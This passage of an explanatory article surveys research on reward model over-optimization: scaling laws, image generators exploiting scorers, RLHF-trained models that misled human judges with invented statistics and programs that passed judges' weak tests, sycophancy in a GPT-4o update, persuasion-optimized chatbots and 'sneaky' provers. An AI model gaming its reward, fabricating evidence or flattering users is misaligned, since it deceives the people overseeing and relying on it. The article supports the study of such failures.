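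Collecting more human comparisons mainly reduces the unshared error. If that error disappeared, the best of 100 outputs would score about 3.5, and its quality would rise from 1.45 to about 1.8. However, the judge's impression would then match the score exactly, so there would be no gap between them to warn of a problem, and the judge would overestimate the quality by 1.8 instead of 1.45.

Human mistakes become shared errors when many people make them in the same direction. Random mistakes, such as a tired person clicking on the wrong output, favour no particular kind of output and mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons.

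### If extreme errors are common

Quality never falls in this model, however many outputs are drawn. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derived the general rule for a score that is the sum of quality and an independent error. With bell curves centred on zero, the expected quality of an output with a given score is

score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

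Var is the variance. In the illustration, the two errors have a combined variance of 2, so the fraction is 1/3. A higher score then always means higher expected quality, even if most of the increase is error.

The rule fails if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. If the chance of an error larger than x falls only as 1/x³, the largest error among 10,000 outputs will typically be above 20, while the best quality is only about 3.9. The output with the highest score is then almost always the one with the largest error, and its quality is close to that of an output picked at random. As the number of outputs grows, the expected quality of the highest-scoring one falls back towards the average.

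If the heavy tail is in the part of the reward model's error that the judge doesn't share, the judge sees a mediocre output with an enormous score and knows that something has gone wrong. But if the heavy tail is in the shared part, an output of only average quality looks to the judge like the best so far.

### Measuring over-optimization

To describe how much a model has been optimized, researchers usually measure how far its behaviour has moved from the original model's, using the KL divergence:

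KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model produces output y, and π(y) is the probability after optimization. The sum covers all possible outputs, and the logarithm is natural. The KL divergence is 0 if the two models behave identically. If the optimized model always gives an answer that the original gave 1% of the time, the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6.

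Tracking real quality at many levels of optimization would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90,000 of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and used the gold score as the measure of true quality. As optimization continued, the smaller model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

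With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The number α reflects how quickly optimization helps at first, and β reflects how strongly over-optimization reduces the gain. Both depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are again invented values, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, or choosing the best of about 147 outputs. At a KL divergence of 9 (about 22,000 outputs), the gain is a quarter below its peak, and at 16 (about 24 million outputs), it is zero.

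Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 outputs, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably doesn't hold for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Reinforcement learning requires far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same change in score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare them. The two methods look much more alike at the same score from the smaller reward model.

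The bell-curve illustration can explain α but not β. The best of n draws from a bell curve grows roughly in proportion to √log n, so score, impression and quality all keep rising roughly in proportion to d. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the errors don't follow the distributions they had assumed, or something other than independent error also contributes. One possibility is that errors displace quality, for example if lettering that a scorer can read easily takes up so much of a picture that little else fits.

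Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimization but did not over-optimize more. Penalizing KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training early, although the team warned that this result might depend on their settings.

This setup treats the gold model's scores as the truth, so if the gold model learned a mistake from the people whose judgments trained it, outputs that exploit the mistake count as good. The curves therefore show only the harm from errors that the smaller model makes and the gold model doesn't. Where a reward model and its human judges share errors, real quality could start to fall while people's ratings are still rising.

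### How much do more comparisons help?

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. With M comparisons and a permitted KL divergence of K, the achievable gain in quality is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K)

The formula combines two limits, and the lower one determines how much optimization can achieve. First, even with perfect knowledge of quality, optimizing to a KL divergence of K from the original model can't raise average quality by more than √(2K) standard deviations. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in the theory, provide no information about any others. Picking the best of 2M answers gains at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations, and less if only some of the answers suit the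 prompt.

The theory treats answers as unrelated, but real reward models are useful because they generalize from the answers in their training data to new ones, so the experiments are more important evidence. Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on datasets of different sizes, starting at 600 pairs. They then found the best gold score each reward model could reach on 128 new prompts by choosing among up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

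For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain and one based on log M explained 99.0%, a difference too small to show which fits better. Statistical tests favoured √log M for the two larger reward models. The data clearly rule out faster growth, since √M explained only 80.3% of the variation and M itself 57.1%.

So more data helps, but slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The law also implies that developers should increase K in step with log M. In best-of-n, ten times as many comparisons justify choosing among about ten times as many outputs. Developers would risk over-optimization if they used more outputs than that, and would miss possible gains if they used fewer.

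Aouad and colleagues also repeated the experiment with random errors that changed about a third of the labels. The same pattern held, with a slightly worse fit. Such errors cancel out, however, and the team did not test errors that all go in one direction. They left tests with human preferences, and with models trained against the scorer, to future work.

### Reward hacking in image generators

Quality is easier to check without a gold model in text-to-image generation, because researchers can look at the images themselves and ask other people to do the same. Several teams did this in 2026, using scorers ranging from programs that read text in an image to networks trained on millions of human votes.

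Optimizing against a narrow scorer can cause obvious damage. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator FLUX.1 with a reward for lettering that a text-reading program could recognize. The standard training method, Flow-GRPO, made the letters bigger and straighter until they dominated the picture. In one case, a map turned into a giant banner and lost all the map's details. When the reward was instead for showing the right objects in the right colours and positions, the pictures became almost flat drawings. All the examples of this kind that the team showed received full marks from the scorer.

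Reward models trained on human preferences rate the whole image, and generators exploit them in other ways. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against a reward model built from about 800,000 human comparisons. Late in training, the generator added people to scenes when the prompt didn't mention any. It also drifted towards an animated or illustrated style when the prompt didn't ask for realism. The team noticed these patterns by inspecting the images and did not run a user study.

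*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports a drift in the opposite direction. The team's reward model had learned from about 5 million votes on Arena, a website where people compare pictures from unnamed generators. When the team examined 205 cases in which their trained generator had done badly, they repeatedly found unrequested garbled writing, such as meaningless letters on a napkin, and photographic realism in place of the style the prompt requested, such as that of a storybook illustrator. One reward model pushed pictures towards animation and the other pushed them away from it, so a general human preference for one style cannot explain both drifts.

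Some flaws appear with very different scorers. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a generator trained on a human-preference score produced garish colours, while one trained on an object detector's score produced simple scenes centred on a single object. But with every scorer tested, including a combination of these two, the paper reports distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, or merged parts of different things, such as a human body with a bear's head.

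To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that people had judged free of such flaws and one they had judged to contain them. They checked which image each of eight existing scorers rated higher. With ties counted as half a point, the scorers' accuracy ranged from 39% to 68%, where guessing would give 50%. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 of the 202 pairs. This is unshared error, since people saw the flaws and the scorers mostly missed them. The test could not have found errors that people and scorers share, because it included only flaws that people had noticed.

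### When the scores part ways

Developers often watch for reward hacking by tracking a second scorer that they don't use in training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, both scores rose at first, but the second later stalled or fell.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text, as the only reward model. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4%, and two scores that predict human preferences had fallen by less than 0.1%. After 400 steps, the CLIP score was up 7.3%, while the other two were down 2.8% and 4.4%.

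Ba and colleagues also counted how often training improved an image on all four scores they tracked. Training on any one score did this for 8% to 14% of images, and their own method did it for 17%. Average scores can therefore look good even when few images have improved on all four.

A second scorer is useful only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. Ban and colleagues report over-optimization even though their reward model was based on five million votes. When they optimized a newer FLUX model against either that reward model or a public one, the score kept climbing while actual quality soon levelled off and then declined. They also compared the original generator with a version trained only on their vote-based score, taken from its best point in training. One AI judge preferred the trained version for 51% of prompts and another for only 42%.

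The number of votes did matter in the first stage of the team's method, which combines the vote-based score with two other rewards. The trained generator beat the original in 54% of comparisons when the reward model was trained on 10,000 votes, and in 64% when it was trained on the full collection. This slow growth roughly fits Aouad and colleagues' law, but the evidence covers only four dataset sizes and relies on an AI judge.

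### Which hacks did people catch?

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct user study of whether people notice reward hacking. They showed 21 people 20 sets of four images. Each set had one image from the original FLUX.1, one from a generator trained with the team's own method, and two from generators trained with Flow-GRPO for different lengths of time. For each set, participants picked the image with the most accurate lettering, the one that best matched the prompt, and the one with the highest general quality. They could declare a tie between the three trained generators.

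| Generator | Text-reading score | Chosen for accurate lettering | Chosen for match with prompt | Chosen for quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.58 | 1.9% | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.87 | 5.5% | 33.1% | 33.8% |
| Flow-GRPO, shorter training | 0.87 | 3.8% | 16.9% | 17.9% |
| Flow-GRPO, longer training | 0.95 | 6.2% | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| Tie between the trained generators | – | 82.6% | 13.8% | 7.1% |

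Participants mostly rated the lettering a tie, although the program scored one generator clearly higher than the other two. The program has trouble reading slanted letters, and in one example it gave only half marks to slanted text that people could read correctly. Larger, straighter letters therefore raised the score without making the text more accurate to a human reader. The original generator rarely won on lettering, so the training had probably improved the text before it began to exploit the program.

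Participants noticed the damage, giving the generator with the highest score the fewest votes for quality and for matching the prompt. When the paper's own method and Flow-GRPO both scored 0.87, participants chose the paper's method for quality almost twice as often, so the score alone was not enough to tell how much damage the training had done. The study was small, with only 20 sets of images, and participants compared the pictures side by side, which an overseer who sees only the final picture cannot do.

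Some reward hacks are harder than others to detect without comparing the output to the original model's. Ban and colleagues built automatic detectors for the two problems they had found. Their detector for garbled writing uses a single image. They considered one image insufficient for detecting the drift towards photographic realism, so that detector compares the image with the original generator's picture for the same prompt. A human reviewer would probably need the comparison too, because a realistic picture looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the generator used to interpret the prompt.

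An inserted person, such as a woman on a country road, is also a flaw only if the prompt rules her out. Ban and colleagues treat such additions as legitimate creative choices when the prompt leaves room for them. It is not always clear whether a prompt does. Two members of the team sorted 400 prompts into strict, neutral and open ones, and their labels matched an AI classifier's on 78%.

### Why good scorers leave subtler flaws

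Han, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, argue that hacks are easier to notice with a narrow scorer. In theory, optimization with a KL penalty only changes how likely each of the original generator's pictures is, so it can't produce a picture that the original would never have made. In practice, training methods for image generators often drop this constraint, so the generator can drift away from realistic pictures. A narrow scorer, such as a text-reading program, doesn't penalize this drift, so the damage is plain to see. A scorer that rates the whole picture penalizes most visible damage, so any remaining drift is harder to spot.

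A scorer whose ratings of pictures are closer to people's leaves less unshared error, meaning error that people can see but the scorer misses. The evidence only partly supports this, because a picture optimized against a reward model trained on millions of votes still had garbled writing on a napkin, which is easy to see.

Better reward models lead to images that people like more. *HPSv3++* (2026) trained the same generator in the same way against an older and a newer reward model. Twelve people compared the resulting images for 100 prompts and chose the one that matched the prompt better and looked better overall. They preferred images from the generator trained against the newer reward model 77.5% of the time. The study did not include images from the original generator, so it doesn't show whether training against either reward model also introduced flaws.

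Ba and colleagues' user study has a similar limitation. Ten annotators saw pairs of images for 300 prompts in random order and judged them on appeal and faithfulness to the prompt. Each pair had one image from the team's new method and one from a competing method. The annotators preferred the new method to the untrained generator in 76% of comparisons, and to a generator trained on an established human-preference score in 74%. These similar percentages suggest that training on the score did little to improve the images in the annotators' judgment, even though it raised the score for 88% of images in a separate automatic test. But the annotators never compared the untrained generator directly with the one trained on the score.

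### Votes as a test

In the largest human test, Ban and colleagues put their finished generator on Arena, where people voted without knowing which generator had made which picture. Its rating was 69 points higher than the original's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. The finished generator combined the vote-based score with other rewards and with detectors for known hacks. Ban and colleagues did not test the version trained only on votes in the same way, so it is unclear how strongly voters would have rejected it.

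These votes are good evidence that people prefer the new pictures, but weaker evidence that the pictures are of better quality, because the reward model had learned from votes on the same website. If voters tend to overlook a certain kind of flaw, the reward model would learn not to penalize it, and a generator that exploited that flaw would still do well in the vote.

Missing objects may be a flaw of this kind. Ban and colleagues found that their vote-based score largely failed to reflect whether a picture contained everything the prompt asked for, because votes seldom depend clearly on it. Liu and colleagues noticed that their reward model tended to score an attractive picture with a small mismatch higher than a plainer one that followed the prompt exactly. Neither team tested whether human voters had the same tendency.

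As a remedy, Ban and colleagues had an AI model turn each prompt into a checklist averaging 18 yes-or-no questions, and rewarded the generator for every requirement it met. A generator trained only on the checklist beat the original in just 37% of comparisons, according to an AI judge, and its pictures lost detail. Adding the vote-based score raised this to 59%. The figure reached 64% when the team also penalized unrequested additions for prompts that called for strict adherence.

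## Do people judge written answers less accurately after such optimization?

Written answers are harder to check than pictures. People can often spot a flaw in a picture, such as a duplicated limb, just by looking, but to check a written answer they usually have to compare it with a source text or run a program. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether optimizing written answers makes people worse at judging them. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training a model against a scorer that stands in for human raters.

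Judges in the study accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models than from the same models before training. A later critique found serious faults in how the team had trained its models, so whether people misjudged these models' answers is a separate question from whether ordinary training would produce such models.

### Three kinds of reward

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards: correctness, which experts with unlimited time could establish; the rating a person gives under a time limit; and the training reward, an automatic substitute for human ratings. If confident rhetoric misleads raters, the training reward may favour it too.

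To measure correctness, the team needed tasks with known answers. One was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 3,800 words. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the right answer to each question. The model had to choose between this answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice. The other task was APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

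For the reading task, the team trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 against two reward models. The task-specific one had learned from people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. The general one had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter prompts and compare two chatbots' replies.

The team didn't have enough human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so it studied how its judges worked. Because the judges wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the team rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the judges' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation between one judge and another (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and the verdicts (0.49).

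### What the judges did

Thirty-five people from the freelancing site Upwork judged the reading answers, and ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The team had hired 45 and 20 respectively, but dropped those who did badly in a trial round, including reading judges who blindly agreed with the model. Judges had three minutes for a reading answer and ten for a program. They could search the passage or run the program on their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. They didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and nobody judged the same question twice.

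The team sampled 250 questions for each task. An answer counted as approved if the judge gave it a more than 50% chance of being correct, so "not sure" counted as a rejection.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after | False positive rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
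| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Judges would have accepted about 30 out of 100 wrong programs before training and 48 after. The false positive rates come only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong doesn't distort the comparison.

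After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, judges did worse than chance. They accepted more wrong answers but probably also rejected more right ones, since approval rose by only 6 points while the false positive rate rose by 24. They could no longer tell much about whether an answer was right from how convincing its argument was.

Wen and colleagues checked whether a few easily misled judges could explain the results. After training, the error rate rose for 71% of judges with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general reward model and 90% on the programming task. The statistical evidence is weakest for programming (p = 0.049), which had only ten judges. The judges did not reduce their effort. Those on the reading task used their full three minutes both before and after training, and those on the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's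 programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

Judges also became more confident in their mistakes. On the reading task, they more often said they were 100% sure that a wrong answer was right. On the programming task, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because programmers know that difficult code often has bugs. The team warned against treating these figures as real probabilities, since the payment scheme discouraged people from answering "not sure".

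### How wrong answers became convincing

The reading model invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer. After training, its invented evidence was more persuasive. In an argument about open-access publishing, the trained model included made-up statistics, which the judge cited as a reason for agreeing. The model also picked real lines from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which made the argument harder to refute even for a judge who looked them up.

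The arguments also became more consistent. Before training, the model might start by defending answer A and finish by defending answer B, an easy mistake to spot. After training, it usually defended one answer throughout, and any faulty step in the reasoning was less obvious.

After training, the model's wrong programs often passed all the tests that a judge wrote, typically three to five, whereas the original model's wrong programs tended to fail the first test. In one example, the judge rejected the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the official tests, but approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

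The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made them harder for people to check accurately. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied more on their own tests, which the programs often passed. The programs also contained fewer of the mistakes that judges look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

As a comparison, the team trained models with true correctness as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The false positive rate rose much less than with the original rewards. On the reading task, this reward did not encourage good arguments, so many judges found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. This suggests that the original rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

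### The missing story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the study's reading experiment with the general reward model, planning to build on it. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave a single letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published starting model chose B for 88.5% of the questions.

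They traced this to two faults in the training code. First, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The same was true of the task-specific reward model.

Second, the code cut the stories to a small fraction of their length before giving them to the model in training. Chandna and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, compare the full and shortened versions, and it found that the shortened story lacked enough information to settle the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The model in training could therefore rarely work out the right answer, so the main way it could still raise its reward was to argue more persuasively.

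To test training without these faults, they gave the full story to both the reward model and the model in training. They switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which could take the longer inputs this required. They also had it reason before answering and gave the reward model more detailed instructions. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

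Chandna and colleagues concluded that the two faults entirely explained the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. Another of their runs, which kept the new model and instructions but brought back the missing and shortened stories, casts doubt on this. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, but the pattern did not return. Changing the model or instructions was therefore enough to prevent the fall in accuracy, although the model needed the full story to become much more accurate.

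That run also leaves open whether human judges would be misled, which can happen without a fall in accuracy if arguments become more convincing but no more correct. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have found the new model's wrong answers more convincing after training, with or without the full story.

The faults in the programming experiment were milder. The experiment's code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. A program that exceeds the limit is likely to fail its tests, so training may have favoured dense code, which could partly explain why the programs were hard to read. But Chandna and colleagues said they would be somewhat surprised if the token limit accounted for most of the effect on judges. The limit also doesn't explain why wrong programs passed the judges' tests. The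 reward is a better explanation, since the team modelled it on the kind of tests that judges write.

### Was it a flaw or the design?

A forum version of the critique appeared in December 2025, with a reply from the original team. The team said it had deliberately built flaws into the reward models to simulate flawed supervision. It still considered the resulting deception of human judges unintended, because nobody had instructed, trained or rewarded the models to deceive people. It left the story out of the reward model's input because real people don't have time to check a long text for every answer. It added that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same limits.

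Chandna and colleagues objected that the earlier research cited for this design had given judges other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine, and that the paper had not mentioned these limits. The second objection is only partly right, because an appendix table lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage isn't among them. But the paper presents the experiment as a "standard RLHF pipeline", and few readers would take that to mean that the reward model had no access to the passage.

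The argument about time has some merit, since 3,800 words take about a quarter of an hour to read at a typical speed and the judges had three minutes. But in that time they could still look up a suspicious quotation, which the reward model couldn't do.

The measurements of human judgment do not depend on who is right about this. The judges didn't know which model they were assessing, tried as hard as before, and accepted more of the trained models' wrong answers. This is good evidence that optimization can make text harder to judge accurately, even for people who have passed a screening test and earn more for being right.

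The reading experiments are much weaker evidence about ordinary training. A developer who gives both the model and the scorer the relevant text may get a more accurate model instead, as Chandna and colleagues did. The programming experiment is more informative because its reward and its judges failed in the same way, by checking only simple cases. A reward model trained on those judges' verdicts might well have had the same weakness. Even so, two easy tests are an unusually weak check on a program, and developers can train on much larger sets.

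The disagreement is largely about whether it is easier to raise the score by answering correctly or by persuading the scorer. If the model can find the right answer and the scorer can recognize it, training is likely to favour correct answers. If either condition fails, persuasion may be easier. Shortening the stories made both conditions fail, so these experiments can't show what happens when only the scorer lacks information.

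### When only the chatbot knows the answer

Shopping advice is one such case, because a seller's chatbot may have product information that the customer lacks. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise customers choosing between three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, such as a television's resolution, while the customer had to ask about them.

The team trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation. It trained the other on ratings that also took into account a simulation of what would happen after the purchase, a method it called hindsight simulation. A language model gave the ratings in both cases. The team then recruited 200 people, who each had a requirement to meet, such as 8K resolution, and got advice from one of the two chatbots. They rated it before learning whether their purchase met the requirement and again afterwards.

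| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome (1–5) | Rating after the outcome (1–5) | Actual benefit | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings with hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The measure of benefit is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement, and positive for buying one that does, up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product. On average, then, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

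People rated the two chatbots almost the same before they knew the outcome. For the first chatbot, these early ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the customers did. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, but none of them did.

The shortened stories can't explain this result, because the chatbot had all the facts it needed. The result supports the view that training can favour false claims when the scorer can't check them. But it doesn't directly test training on human ratings, because a language model gave the ratings. The human study also can't show how much damage the training did, because it had no group that used the chatbot as it was before training. The team's simulations suggest that the training did some damage, because customers' actual benefit fell as training on immediate ratings continued.

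*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports similar changes in language. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the highest satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. Four kinds of misleading language also became more common on a shopping benchmark. On questions about politics, weasel words (vague hedges) increased by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1%. Unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to create a false impression) increased less. These figures measure how often misleading language appeared, not how often it misled readers.

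### Training a model to change people's minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots optimized for persuasion. In three experiments, chatbots tried to persuade nearly 77,000 British adults of a political position. The team trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. They then used best-of-n sampling, in which the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the participant the one with the highest predicted effect.

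Using a reward model to choose among drafts increased the average change in opinion by 2.3 points on a scale of 0 to 100 for two open models. The smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, went from changing opinions by about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger commercial model. Commercial models gained less, about 0.6 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' drafts may differ less from each other, so the reward model has less to choose from.

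Persuasive conversations tended to contain more factual claims. Selection by the reward model added about one checkable claim per conversation for the open models. Across the three experiments, the methods that made chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People apparently responded to the amount of evidence without being able to check all of it, as Wen and colleagues' judges did with invented statistics.

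The experiment shows that a reward model can learn what influences real people, and that using it to choose among a dozen drafts is enough to apply what it learned. It doesn't measure how often people were wrong, because political opinions usually have no correct answer. Ordinary reward models instead learn which answers people prefer, though a convincing argument can make an answer both more influential and more preferred.

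*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) used reinforcement learning with a change in the listener's belief as the only reward. In one set of tests, a model went from about one invented claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. But the listeners were language models, and people might be more suspicious of some tactics, such as direct demands to update a belief.

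### Do people learn which answers to distrust?

Wen and colleagues' judges saw each question only once, but people might become more sceptical of an AI model that is often wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that this depends on whether people find out the right answers. Their participants answered 30 tricky two-option questions about topics such as physics and probability. Participants then discussed five of these questions with an assistant that argued for an assigned answer, and they could change their own answers.

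When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, while one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the assistant that had been right persuaded participants 38% of the time, and the one that had been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time. The researchers concluded that these participants had not learned to tell the two apart. Trust in the assistants tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

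Overseers often get no such evidence, and may judge thousands of outputs without learning which of their judgments were wrong. But the questions were unusually hard. A separate group of students who tried them got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing would. Experts reviewing work in their own field should have more knowledge to draw on.

The assistants had instructions to argue for an answer and no special training against human judges, so a model can mislead people without such training. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also found that, in a quiz that rewarded correct answers, people's accuracy fell when the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong ones. The model was more persuasive than human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed, though its influence, unlike theirs, weakened over repeated interactions.

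An explanation can make people more likely to accept an answer even when the model wasn't asked to persuade them. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people earned a bonus for correctly judging whether an AI model's answers were right. They accepted more answers, including wrong ones, when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. The study was small, with 25 participants per condition and eight answers each. It suggests that showing judges an argument may account for part of the false positive rate in Wen and colleagues' reading task. This can't explain why the rate rose after training, because the judges saw arguments both before and after.

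### The update that users liked

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval has already led models to mislead people in real products, but point out that those cases involved feedback from users. Users react to answers to their own questions, whereas paid annotators usually follow instructions on what to reward.

The best-known example of training on user feedback going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

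OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed the model's memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that, together, they had weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

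Before the release, the evidence was mixed:

- Automated tests generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and how much people use the model.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off". They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

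OpenAI had to decide whether testers' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check on the new reward because both relied partly on the same kind of rating. The Arena test of the image generator had the same problem. But in OpenAI's case there is direct evidence that the ratings missed something, because the company rejected the model with the better ratings.

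The testers spent a long time with the model and considered how it behaved overall, while a user's thumbs-up usually concerns a single reply. This may have helped the testers notice a change that was hard to see in any one answer. OpenAI has since said it will give testers' impressions more weight and block releases because of them even when user trials look good.

The case is weaker evidence about how well experts detect such problems in general. OpenAI didn't publish the ratings or say how many testers had doubts. It also didn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine, so readers can't calculate the testers' false alarm rate.

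## Can outputs be made easier for people to check?

Wen and colleagues' judges and OpenAI's testers had to judge a model's outputs as written. Another approach is to make the outputs easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write more legible solutions to grade-school maths problems, meaning solutions whose correctness a person can check more easily and accurately.

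OpenAI researchers first trained a large model from the GPT-4 family with a reward only for correct final answers. A program compared each answer with the known one, so there was no learned scorer to exploit. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from the model before this training. They made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking matters most.

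Unlike the rewards Wen and colleagues used, this reward could not favour answers that fooled people. People's judgments still got worse, apparently because nothing in the training favoured clear writing.

### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues' remedy uses two models. A large one, the prover, writes solutions. A much smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely each solution is to be correct. Ideally, the pair would have two properties:

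- Completeness: for every problem, the prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every wrong solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

A useful verifier must accept correct solutions as well as reject wrong ones, so one that rejects everything is sound but useless. If both properties held perfectly, the prover would solve every problem and every accepted solution would be right. Real networks never achieve this, so the team measured how often the prover was right and how hard it was to find wrong solutions that the verifier accepted.

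### One round of training

Training alternates between the two models for several rounds, each of which has three steps:

1. The team collects right and wrong solutions to half of the training problems, from the original prover and from provers of earlier rounds. A new verifier learns to score right solutions above wrong ones for the same problem, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. A fresh copy of the prover works on the other half of the problems. Its instructions assign it one of two roles at random. In the "helpful" role it earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do.
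3. The team adds the new prover's solutions to the data for the next verifier. Only this data carries over, since both models start each round from their original weights.

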